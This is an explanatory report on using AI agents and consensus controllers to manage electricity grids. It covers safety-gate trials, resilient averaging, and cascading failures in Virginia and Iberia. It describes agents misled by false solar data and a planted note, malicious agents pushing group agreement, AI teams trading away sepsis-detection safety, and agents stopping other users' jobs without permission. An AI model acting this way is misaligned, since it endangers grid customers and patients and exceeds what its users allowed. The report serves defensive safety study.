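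Every release that went over the limit in the wrong-phase cases had passed the checks as Xia wrote them, so the agents had not ignored the rules. A script that followed the same rules exactly did no better, letting through 6 of the 23 unsafe requests. Rules short enough to put in a prompt are cruder than the statistical tests in the gate, and Xia suggests that the rules replaced the agents' own judgement with something worse. In Opus's one violation under false data, the voltage was only 0.04% over the limit after a partial release.

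The gate removed seven of the eight violations that occurred under ordinary instructions and added none. In the remaining case, the records had the wrong phase and a partial release took the voltage to 1.0524 pu. The gate reduced capacity by at most 4 percentage points of the safe power.

There were only seven changes, but all went in the same direction. If the gate had no effect, that would happen only about 1.6% of the time. The evidence for each model separately is weaker. Five of the seven violations were Haiku's, and even five changes would all go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time.

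The gate helped the script that treated its data as correct much more than it helped the agents. With the large distortion, it cut the script's violations from 29 of 29 unsafe requests to one. The agents were already careful, so the gate prevented a violation in only about 2% of their unsafe requests. An operator can't know in advance whether an agent with a new model or a changed prompt will be as careful.

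An agent's trial releases can also cause problems. The agents made trial releases in 1,027 of the 1,500 runs, and in seven of those runs the trial itself raised the voltage above 1.05 pu, though by no more than 0.07%. The gate calculates whether a trial is safe before starting it. A system that lets an agent make trial releases should check them like any other action, because they affect the voltage customers receive.

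### Does it help to make the check compulsory?

The day after the main trials, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. An agent could propose a set of export limits, and the checker would read the meters, make a trial release if necessary, and accept or refuse the proposal. If it accepted, it issued a digital token valid only for those limits.

In the voluntary version, the grid carried out whatever the agent decided, with or without a token. In the compulsory version, it carried out an approval only with a matching token. The agents' instructions differed by one sentence between the two versions. Each model handled 298 runs per version, all on new requests. This time, the planted note accompanied all the false data.

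Haiku used the voluntary checker in 93% of its runs and Sonnet in all of them. When a request contained the planted note, Haiku still used the checker 91% of the time. Agents may therefore be more likely to check when one tool does the whole job than when they have to choose the meters and do the comparison themselves. But the requests differed from those in the main trials, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

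Making the check compulsory raised Haiku's use of it to 99.7% but did not reduce violations. Haiku had 10 violations among 164 unsafe requests when the check was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory. Sonnet had 11 and 14. These increases are small enough to be chance.

Making the check mandatory could not help because the remaining mistakes were the checker's own. Every violation came from a proposal that the checker had accepted, except one in which the checker's trial release slightly exceeded the limit. When the check was voluntary, the agents submitted 23 approvals without a matching token, and none caused a violation.

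Almost all the accepted but unsafe proposals involved a solar system that the records listed on the wrong phase. As before, most had passed a trial at a quarter of the requested power. Of the 135 proposals the checker accepted after a quarter-power trial, 44 were unsafe, compared with 1 of the 119 it accepted after a half-power trial. Correcting the phase records or running larger trials would prevent more of these violations than forcing agents to use the checker more often.

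A language model may not have been necessary for this task. Xia also tested a script that rejected requests the twin showed to be unsafe and sent the rest to the checker. The script had 11 violations and released 77% of the safe power. Haiku released 77% in the voluntary version and 72% in the compulsory one, while Sonnet released 81% and 79%. If an operator only needs to set export limits from numerical data, the script does about as well, costs almost nothing to run and can't follow a planted instruction. To be worth using, an agent would have to handle the tickets, notes and exceptions around the decision.

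The argument for a compulsory check is stronger when the software does not check voluntarily. Another of Xia's scripts never used the checker and caused 72 violations among the 164 unsafe requests. Once the grid required a token, the script caused none, but it could no longer release any power. The agents released 5 percentage points less safe power with Haiku and 2 with Sonnet under the requirement, though both differences could be due to chance. The requirement would still protect the operator if a model update, or a more persuasive note than Xia's, led an agent to stop using the checker.

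## What happens when agents must agree with one another?

Controllers that reach agreement by averaging can all end up following one faulty member. A simple filter that discards some of the numbers prevents this under known conditions, but the proofs assume that each controller averages the numbers it keeps, which language model agents often fail to do. In experiments with small models, faulty agents more often stopped a group from agreeing than steered it to a wrong value. Groups can also do harm when every agent works correctly, because each looks after its own task and nobody checks the combined result.

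### How averaging shares a load

A microgrid is a small local grid that can run by itself. Its generators and batteries have to share the demand, and a common rule is that each should run at the same percentage of its capacity, so that none is overloaded while another stands idle. Without a central computer, the controllers can settle on that percentage by consensus. Each sends its current value to its neighbours, averages the values it receives with its own, and repeats:

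new xᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the value that controller j holds and wᵢⱼ is the weight that controller i gives it. Each controller's weights add up to 1. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) explains that the values converge on a weighted average of the starting values if messages can travel between any two controllers, directly or through others. Generators can use the same procedure to agree on the cost of one more unit of power, so that the cheaper ones produce more. Neighbouring microgrids can use it to decide how much each should contribute when one of them runs short.

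### One stuck controller

Suppose four controllers, all in contact with one another, each estimate the percentage of capacity at which the generators should run. Three estimate 50, 52 and 54. The fourth is stuck at 80, whatever the others report.

Under plain averaging, the three healthy controllers move to (50 + 52 + 54 + 80) / 4 = 59. In the next round they average their three values of 59 with the fourth controller's 80, which gives 64.25. Their distance from 80 shrinks by a quarter each round, so they approach 80 wherever they started. If demand calls for about 52%, generators at 80% would produce about 50% more power than customers use, unless their local controls held them back.

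A filter changes the outcome. Each healthy controller sorts the four values, discards the lowest and the highest, and averages the other two.

| Round | Healthy controllers, plain averaging | Healthy controllers, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50, 52, 54 | 50, 52, 54 |
| 1 | 59 | 53 |
| 2 | 64.25 | 53 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 53 |
| 10 | 78.4 | 53 |

The filter makes the agreed value somewhat less accurate. The average of the three healthy values is 52, but the controllers settle at 53 because they discarded the healthy 50 along with the 80.

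The filter also can't remove a wrong value that looks ordinary. If the fourth controller were stuck at 50, the others would settle at 51, and if it were stuck at 54, they would settle at 53. Both results stay between 50 and 54. The same limit applies to consensus manipulation, in which an attacker chooses the fourth value. The attacker can influence the result but can't move it to 80.

### When does the filter work?

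Discarding one value from each end is not enough if two of the four controllers are faulty. With values of 50, 52, 80 and 80, the healthy controllers would keep 52 and 80 and move to their average, 66, then to 73 in the next round.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gives the general rule that a group of N members, B of them faulty, can be certain of reaching agreement only if N ≥ 3B + 1. A group therefore needs at least four members to tolerate one faulty member, and at least seven to tolerate two. The rule covers the worst case, in which a faulty member sends different values to different neighbours. Exact agreement also takes at least B + 1 rounds of messages. If some members can't contact each other directly, the network must stay connected after the loss of any 2B members.

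These conditions guarantee only that some suitable procedure exists. The filter needs a better-connected network than they require, because each controller discards some of the values it receives. For example, eight controllers might form two groups of four, with each controller connected to the three others in its group and to one in the other group. Every controller in the first group holds the value 50, and every controller in the second holds 54. Each controller receives a single value that differs from its own, discards it as extreme and keeps its current value. The groups never agree, although no controller is faulty and the network would stay connected after losing any three. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes this kind of stalemate.

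Researchers therefore use a stricter measure of how well a network is connected. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of controllers, at least one group contains a controller with r or more neighbours outside its own group. If each healthy controller has at most F faulty neighbours, the filter is guaranteed to work on a (2F + 1)-robust network. With one faulty neighbour, that guarantee requires a 3-robust network, but the network with two groups of four is only 1-robust.

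A less demanding condition applies if the whole network has at most F faulty controllers and each sends the same value to all its neighbours, as a stuck controller does. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) gives the exact requirement, called (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness, which also depends on how many controllers have enough neighbours outside their own group. A fully connected network of four controllers, one of them stuck, meets this requirement.

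When the network is good enough, the healthy controllers converge on one value between their lowest and highest starting values. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) points out that no controller has to know the layout of the network or work out which neighbour is faulty. That suits a feeder whose devices belong to many owners.

This filtering requires extra communication links and usually slows agreement. A controller may discard up to 2F of its neighbours' values in each round, so with F = 1 and three neighbours, it may be left with one value besides its own. If the communication links follow the wires of a branching feeder, a controller at the end of a branch has only one neighbour, and the filter could discard that neighbour's value, leaving the controller with only its own.

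An operator can also check an agreement against a measurement that the controllers didn't supply. In one of Annaswamy's simulated attacks, a feeder lost 45 kW of local generation, and its imports through the substation rose from 1,126 to 1,194 kW. The coordinating software could not identify the affected sites, but it detected that imports no longer matched the forecast. It changed the cost terms in the sites' scheduling calculations to favour local generation and cuts in demand, and to penalise line losses more heavily. The remaining sites then exchanged messages with their neighbours to reschedule their devices, and imports fell back to 1,126 kW. Sites with better records of security and reliability generally took on more of the adjustment.

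### Can language model agents agree on a number?

Small language models often fail to agree even when they all cooperate. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of them. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number.

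Only 41.6% of 600 runs without a faulty member ended in a valid agreement within 50 rounds. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the 8-billion-parameter version in 15.8%. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Warning the larger model that malicious agents might be present reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. An operator who adds such a warning to an agent's instructions should test how it affects ordinary cooperation.

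The researchers then added one to four malicious agents to eight healthy ones. Even one malicious agent made agreement much rarer. Most failed runs reached the time limit, and groups seldom stopped on an invalid value.

Anand and Pappas tried the mathematicians' filter on a similar game. Fifteen healthy agents, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, exchanged numbers without justifications. Malicious agents pushed towards the two ends of the range. In one test, the software discarded the six highest and six lowest values before the healthy agents read the rest, regardless of how many agents were malicious. The table shows how often all the healthy agents finished on the same number.

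| Malicious agents | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the filter also helped in the paper's other tests with fully connected groups. The group was always large enough for agreement to be possible in theory, so the unfiltered failures came from the way the agents chose their numbers. The result is also useful to an operator who can only guess how many members might be faulty, since overestimating did no harm here. The test favoured the filter, though, because the malicious agents proposed the kind of extreme value that it removes. The filter also added little on a partially connected network, where the healthy agents usually agreed without it as long as the number of malicious agents stayed within the theoretical limit for that network.

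Controllers still have to act when they can't agree. If generators keep following their old targets while demand changes, the delay can become a problem. A design that relies on agreement between agents therefore needs a time limit and a safe default, such as a low fixed export cap.

### Which assumptions fail?

The proofs about averaging depend on three properties. Each new value lies within the range of the old ones, the group's average stays the same, and the weight a member gives its neighbour doesn't depend on how the neighbour words its message. Only the first is essential to the filter's guarantee, since filtering already shifts the average.

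*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured all three in eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In each of 73,080 exchanges, the model had apparently already stated a confidence, such as 35%, in a claim. In most exchanges, it then read another agent's figure and gave a new one. The claims covered facts, popular myths and questions with no settled answer.

All three properties failed. Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of the new figures lay outside the range of the two old ones. Some of this was drift that also occurred without a message from another agent, but under a stricter count that allowed for drift, 4% to 38% still lay outside. When the two agents clearly disagreed, 5% to 24% of the changes moved the figure away from the other agent's view, which can't happen in a weighted average with positive weights.

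Wording mattered as well. Dhayalkar fitted a rule to the answers of each of eight models and used it to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. Changing only the style of the messages, for example from hedged to assertive, typically moved a group's final confidence by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model. For four of the models, simulated groups came to believe false claims regardless of how the agents were connected.

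Stubborn agents had a different effect from the stuck controller in the four-controller example. When 10% of the simulated agents refused to change their minds, the average moved by at most 15 percentage points, but far fewer groups reached agreement. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share that did fell from 100% to zero. Groups also stalled in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment. Both studies used small models, and beliefs about trivia may not change the way a generator's target does.

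For a grid, the failure of the first property matters most. If the filter removes the 80 and a language model then chooses a new value based on the remaining 52 and 54, the model could pick a number outside that range, so the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. The designer can restore it by having ordinary software do both the filtering and the averaging. The agent would then supply only its starting estimate, and the filter would treat an agent with a bad estimate like any other faulty controller.

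The number of faulty members must still stay within a limit. If three of the four agents use the same wrong forecast and propose 80, the filter discards the only healthy value and the group agrees on 80. Agents built on the same model are especially likely to make the same choice from the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to divide themselves between two resources. Giving group members different numbers, instead of showing them all the same one, barely changed the overall share of requests for each resource. But it mixed the choices within groups, and nine of the 24 groups then completed all their jobs.

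### Should agents exchange reasons or only numbers?

An agent that reads its neighbours' explanations can accept a bad one. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on questions with known answers. Four used a strong model, two used a weaker one, and the seventh gave wrong answers while claiming to be completely confident.

Agents lost much more accuracy when they gave more weight to neighbours who said they were confident than when they scored their neighbours' answers themselves. With the first method, the strong agents' accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 85% to 17%, with GPT-5 as the strong model and all agents connected. With the second, each agent discarded up to three answers that scored lower than its own and then reconsidered, and the strong agents' accuracy fell from 83% to 82%. On mathematics problems, with older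 models, accuracy fell from 81% to 50% with the first method and to 78% with the second.

An agent should never set the weight of its own message. Having the receiver score messages instead takes two model calls per agent in each round, and it works only if the receiver can judge the answer. An agent can redo a neighbour's arithmetic, but it needs a meter reading to tell whether the voltage at the end of a feeder is 1.038 or 1.042 pu.

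Agents that exchanged only numbers would be unable to persuade one another, but they could also fail to share information that the group needs. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) gave each agent in a group of four one private fact about the coming week and asked the group to plan staffing for three roles. The agents used models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. After ten rounds, 91.7% of the groups that exchanged explanations had agreed on a plan close to the correct one, compared with 3.3% of the groups that exchanged only numbers.

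In a harder task, the agents had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. They reached an accurate agreement in 38.3% of runs with explanations and 0.4% of runs with bare numbers. In 15.4% of the runs with bare numbers, the group agreed on a wrong plan, so agreement alone is poor evidence that a decision is right. Gao did not include a faulty agent, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit of explanations would remain if one were present.

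The staffing task also shows a limit of the filter. For some roles, every private fact changed the answer in the same direction, which put the correct number outside the range of the agents' first estimates. The same could happen on a feeder. Suppose the normal export limit is 5 megawatts and three agents each know about a different problem that lowers it by 0.5. Each proposes 4.5 megawatts, so the average is 4.5 with or without the filter. If the effects add up, however, the safe limit is 3.5.

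Averaging suits controllers that hold imperfect estimates of the same quantity. When agents hold different facts, they need to combine the facts before anyone calculates a limit. They could do this by entering each fact in a fixed field, along with its source, and leaving the calculation to a grid program. An agent might still enter something false, but it would have less opportunity to argue for it.

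### When one agent's output is another's input

Agents can also work in a chain, without voting or averaging. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a rural grid with 45.7 megawatts of adjustable renewable generation and 27.5 megawatt-hours of storage. Every 15 minutes, a forecaster predicted demand and renewable output, an estimator calculated the voltages, and a dispatcher controlled the batteries and decided how much generation to curtail. Only the dispatcher was a language model, a tiny one with 0.83 million parameters that the researchers had trained for this task.

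The researchers inserted errors into the agents' messages, such as a wrong unit, an outdated value or two swapped locations. Only 3 of the 257 errors inserted early in the chain, in the forecaster's and estimator's messages, led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the dispatcher's output. In the worst case, a wrong unit or scale raised the voltage at seven connection points above the limit, to as much as 1.067 pu.

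The dispatcher had learned from a controller that stayed 0.004 pu inside the voltage limits, which may be one reason so few early errors did harm. The figure of 3 in 257 doesn't apply to attacks, because the inserted errors, unlike the false solar data that defeated Xia's ordinary gate, were not designed to get a particular action approved.

GridAnchor is a layer of software between the agents and the equipment. It compares every message with the measurements and a simplified grid model. When a message doesn't fit, GridAnchor substitutes a more trustworthy value and prompts the later agents to try again. If the dispatcher's answer still looks wrong, GridAnchor replaces it with the nearest action that the grid model predicts is safe.

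GridAnchor detected errors only slightly better than the best of six simpler detectors, and the difference could be due to chance. It scored 0.846 against 0.837, on a scale where 1 means ranking every wrong message above every correct one. Another method, which compared the outputs of several copies of each agent and was given the minimum size of error that counted, scored 0.874. GridAnchor was better than these methods at finding errors in voltage estimates and in the dispatcher's actions, which it can check against physics.

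In three runs of 16 simulated days each, no voltage left the permitted range with GridAnchor. Conventional bad-data detection with the same repair step left 0.0002% of voltages outside the range, compared with 0.07% when there was no protection. A plain safety filter that corrected every unsafe action, without looking for the agent at fault, also prevented all violations. But it curtailed 50 megawatt-hours of renewable energy, compared with 32.7 for GridAnchor and 30 for a controller with perfect information. Checking the final action was therefore enough to keep the voltage safe. Finding the faulty message mainly saved energy, and it would also help an operator repair the right component.

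The forecaster's own mistakes about demand remained hard to find. GridAnchor flagged only 27% of them, because a wrong forecast for one location leaves almost no trace in the measurements taken at the same time. Comparing copies of the forecaster found even fewer, 19%, because copies trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

### Who checks the combined result?

Suppose the highest voltage on a feeder is 1.035 pu and two agents handle requests from different aggregators, each of which would add 0.010 pu. Each agent calculates a voltage of 1.045 pu, which is correct at the time, and approves its request. Together, the two approved requests raise the voltage to 1.055 pu.

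Two 2026 studies examined how groups of agents come to neglect a shared result. Neither tested a grid.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

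Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A good safety result for a single agent, or for a team on a different task, is therefore weak evidence that a team will be safe.

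Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem for someone else. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data. If they found that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it, and often treated the problem as outside their assignment. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

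Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and for one programmer to have the job of meeting them, with authority to change anyone's work. On the feeder, the equivalent would be one agent or program that studies all the proposed releases together and can stop any of them.

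On a real feeder, though, the agents may work for competing companies. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different user and had to share a scarce resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives results for three of the settings, with teams whose members could message each other.

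| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release queue: value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

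The computing budget most resembles export capacity on a feeder, because the users together wanted more than was available and some jobs mattered more than others. As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, although this usually improved the group's score. An aggregator's agent should not be able to do the same to another company's batteries.

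Adding a leader to the Claude teams helped with the computing budget at every group size. In the fourth setting, where personal assistants placed a group order or booking, letting only a leader confirm the order made almost no difference. The problem there was timing. Agents had nearly always sent the crucial request to the agent placing the order, but it reached that agent's context before the order went through in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs met the request, compared with 46% when the runs were simply repeated.

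A safety gate can apply the same rule to the two releases on the feeder. It should check them one at a time, adding each approved release to its calculation before checking the next, even if the inverters have not yet responded. The calculated voltage for the second request would then be 1.055 pu, and the gate would reject the request or allow only part of it.

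## Can many agents or devices fail at the same time?

Many agents or devices can fail at the same time, even if they have different owners and nobody attacks them. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand in Virginia disconnected from the grid during an 82-second disturbance because many sites reacted in the same way. In April 2025, power plants in Spain disconnected one after another as the voltage rose, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. Neither event involved language model agents, but agents at different companies may share a model, provider or data source, and could then make the same mistake at the same time.

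### Why do large numbers usually help?

Grid companies count on their customers not all doing the same thing at once. One household switches on an oven while another turns off its heating, so total demand changes slowly. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), grid operation has depended on this diversity of loads for a century.

In a large fleet, independent failures remove a predictable share of capacity. Suppose an aggregator controls 100,000 home batteries of 5 kW each, and each battery is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others. About 1,000 will be out at any moment, and the number will almost always be between 900 and 1,100, so the aggregator can plan to lose about 5 MW of its 500 MW.

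Now suppose the batteries never break down but all depend on one vendor's cloud, which is down 1% of the time. Each battery is still unavailable 1% of the time, but the aggregator now loses all 500 MW at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Tests of individual batteries can't distinguish the two cases, because each battery's reliability is the same in both.

Most real fleets lie somewhere in between. If the failures of any two batteries have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number out of service is

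N·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)·ρ]

where N is the number of batteries and p is the chance that any one of them is out. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from its average. With no correlation, it is about 31 batteries. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is about 1,000. Nobody would notice such a weak link by comparing two batteries, but the formula multiplies it by the size of the fleet. Buying more batteries of the same kind doesn't help, because the variation grows along with the fleet.

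### One price signal, 100,000 batteries

The devices in a fleet can also all act at once when nothing has failed. Suppose the price of electricity drops at 2 p.m. and all 100,000 batteries start charging immediately, each at 5 kW. Demand rises by 100,000 × 5 kW = 500 MW within seconds. If the batteries instead start at evenly spaced times over ten minutes, demand rises by 50 MW a minute. The grid still has to supply the full 500 MW, but the control centre has time to bring up other generation.

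The batteries can achieve this without communicating if each waits for a random time of up to ten minutes. About 10,000 will then start in each minute, give or take 100 or so, which keeps the increase very close to 50 MW a minute. Each battery has to choose its own delay, because a single delay set by the vendor for the whole fleet would only postpone the jump. Random starts also help when charging ends, because batteries that start together with the same amount of room to fill will finish together, and 500 MW of demand will disappear at once.

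Staggering the batteries' start times does not prevent local overloads. If 30 of these batteries share a transformer with 100 kW of spare capacity, they will overload it once they are all charging at a total of 150 kW, even if they started at different times. The distribution operator therefore needs to limit total charging power as well as how quickly it changes.

### What happened in Virginia?

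At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. The line's controls automatically tried to reconnect it, which is normal because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another one. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting between 42 and 66 milliseconds. During the faults, the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of its nominal level.

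Data centres protect their computers from such dips by switching to batteries or other backup power. Some systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But many sites were set to stay on backup power after a certain number of dips, typically three within a minute, until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

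With less demand, the grid had too much generation. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 cycles a second and took about four minutes to settle. The highest voltage reached 1.07 pu, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage. NERC did not consider either rise dangerous. However, it pointed out that grid companies had planned for the sudden loss of large power stations but not for such a large loss of demand.

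Everything except the lightning protection worked as its owner intended. The grid's protection cleared each fault correctly, and the data centres kept their computers running. The sites used several designs of backup power, but owners can add the counting rule to more than one of them, so variety among suppliers gives little protection if the equipment follows the same rule.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line out of service in Northern Virginia at 7:56 a.m. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which led a second group, using 1,099 MW, to disconnect as well. Total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, and the control centre restored the balance within nine minutes.

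In the second wave, data centres were reacting to what others had done to protect themselves. An individual site would have had little reason to suspect a problem. According to a commentary in POWER Magazine, the effects on the grid don't appear as a fault in a data centre's own event log.

These events show that a rule can work well at every site where an engineer tests it and still cause trouble when many sites adopt it. They aren't evidence that AI control is dangerous, because although some of the computers may have been running AI, fixed rules in the power equipment determined when they disconnected from the grid.

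### Why did NERC issue its highest alert?

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious, about data centres and other large computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that demand was falling sharply and oscillating within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". Cuthrell's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (2026) reports that in some events the grid lost more than 1,000 MW of demand within seconds. A paper for NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) says that numerous such losses had occurred in the eastern and Texas grids since 2022, and that planning studies had not predicted them.

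This alert treats AI as a user of grid power, not as a controller of the grid. *From Barrier to Bridge* describes how an AI training centre's power use can change sharply in less than a second as jobs start, stop, save their progress or fail. Demand can also swing repeatedly. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists a 2022–2023 case in which data-centre demand in the service area of Dominion, a Virginia utility, kept oscillating at almost 15 cycles a second.

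NERC's alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), sets out seven actions for grid companies, including collecting data centres' protection settings, installing fault recorders, and studying which faults could make many computing loads disconnect at the same time. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but faced no penalty for not taking the actions. In July the US energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards by the end of 2026. PJM expects the rules on staying connected through voltage dips to follow in 2027.

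A language model agent would have been too slow to intervene in any of these events. It could help beforehand by comparing the settings of many sites to find those that would react to the same fault. An engineer would still have to simulate the fault, because the settings alone don't show how the voltage will respond when the first sites disconnect.

### What did investigators find in Spain and Portugal?

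The blackout of 28 April 2025 began with rising voltage. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the report of the expert panel that investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The table combines timings from that article and from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides for the report's publication.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
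| From 12:32:00 | Voltages rise at many points, and large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, along with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
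| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Including smaller losses, more than 2,500 MW of generation went offline in about 78 seconds. According to Digital Substation, 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal then lost power. The lost generation equaled about 8% of that demand. Restoring supply took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in parts of Spain.

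The plants handled reactive power in the same way. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, so when a plant's output fell, it absorbed less and the voltage tended to rise. For example, a plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW. A plant that controlled voltage directly would have absorbed more as the voltage rose.

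Many plants also disconnected too readily. Some had protection settings below the limits in the rules, and some disconnected instantly instead of allowing time for the voltage to fall again. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others.

Data from two inverter manufacturers show that household rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage on the transmission grid rose. These disconnections contributed to a rise of about 317 MW in the net demand of local grids. The exact contribution of small systems remains uncertain because, as pv magazine reports, distribution operators had no production data for generators below 1 MW.

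Spain and Portugal had automatic schemes that cut off customers in an emergency. These worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because they were meant mainly for a shortage of generation and the problem was excessive voltage. Spain also had shunt reactors, which can lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, but staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

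ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* also rejects the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy. ENTSO-E's list of factors includes neither a cyberattack nor AI, so the blackout is not evidence of how agents behave. It is relevant because plants with different owners, technologies and locations disconnected within seconds of each other without exchanging a message, as they all responded to the same rising voltage.

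Virginia and Spain also show that the number of batteries that can safely change power at once depends on the grid and its condition at the time. The loss of 1,500 MW in Virginia barely changed the frequency of the large eastern US grid. In Spain, a reduction of about 500 MW, the size of the battery fleet in the example, helped start a collapse because voltage was already close to its upper limit. The panel recommends smoothing rapid changes in power, as the random delay does.

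On 24 July 2021, part of the European grid briefly split off, and an estimated 3,800 MW of small and medium-sized plants in Spain and Portugal disconnected automatically. New Power's *Wild fire caused European ‘grid split’ event in July* notes that Britain already had a long-running programme to get owners to change the settings that cause such disconnections.

### Shared vendors and clouds

Some devices share software as well as settings, so a single flaw in a popular product can exist at a great many sites, none of which would look important alone. In 2025 the security company Forescout reported 46 new vulnerabilities in products from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA, three of the world's ten largest vendors of solar inverters. The count doesn't show how many inverters were exposed or how likely an attack was. Forescout notified the companies, and SecurityWeek reports that SMA and Sungrow patched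 all of theirs.

Researchers in China concluded that attackers could cause rolling blackouts or damage equipment by misusing cloud AI services, according to ServerNews' *ЦОД как оружие* (2026). This was a research result, not an incident on a working grid. The researchers call for extending cyber defence to how data centres plan their computing work. A cloud company may see a sudden change in its customers' computing only as a scheduling matter, although it can greatly change demand on the local grid.

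### What could agents have in common?

Companies that use the same language model may receive a new version on the same day, which can cause a problem even if the new version isn't faulty. In Xia's tests on the simulated feeder, one model released 76% of the power that was safe to release and another released 68%. If aggregators with a combined 1,000 MW of safe requests all switched from a model like the first to one like the second, they would release 80 MW less at noon. Each company would notice only that its agent had become slightly more cautious, but together these changes would leave the grid operator with a shortfall it had not forecast.

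An outage at the provider would stop all the agents that depend on it, and the grid could lose solar power just as it would if a vendor's cloud failed. When service returns, the agents may release the solar power together if they all start on their backlog of requests at the same time. A random delay would help, as it does with the batteries.

Agents can also fail together by misreading the same message. Suppose a market operator announces a period of high prices but leaves out the time zone. Staff at ten companies might interpret the notice in different ways, or phone to ask. Ten agents built on the same model may well all assume the same wrong time zone and discharge their batteries an hour early. This could happen even though the notice is genuine and comes from a trusted source.

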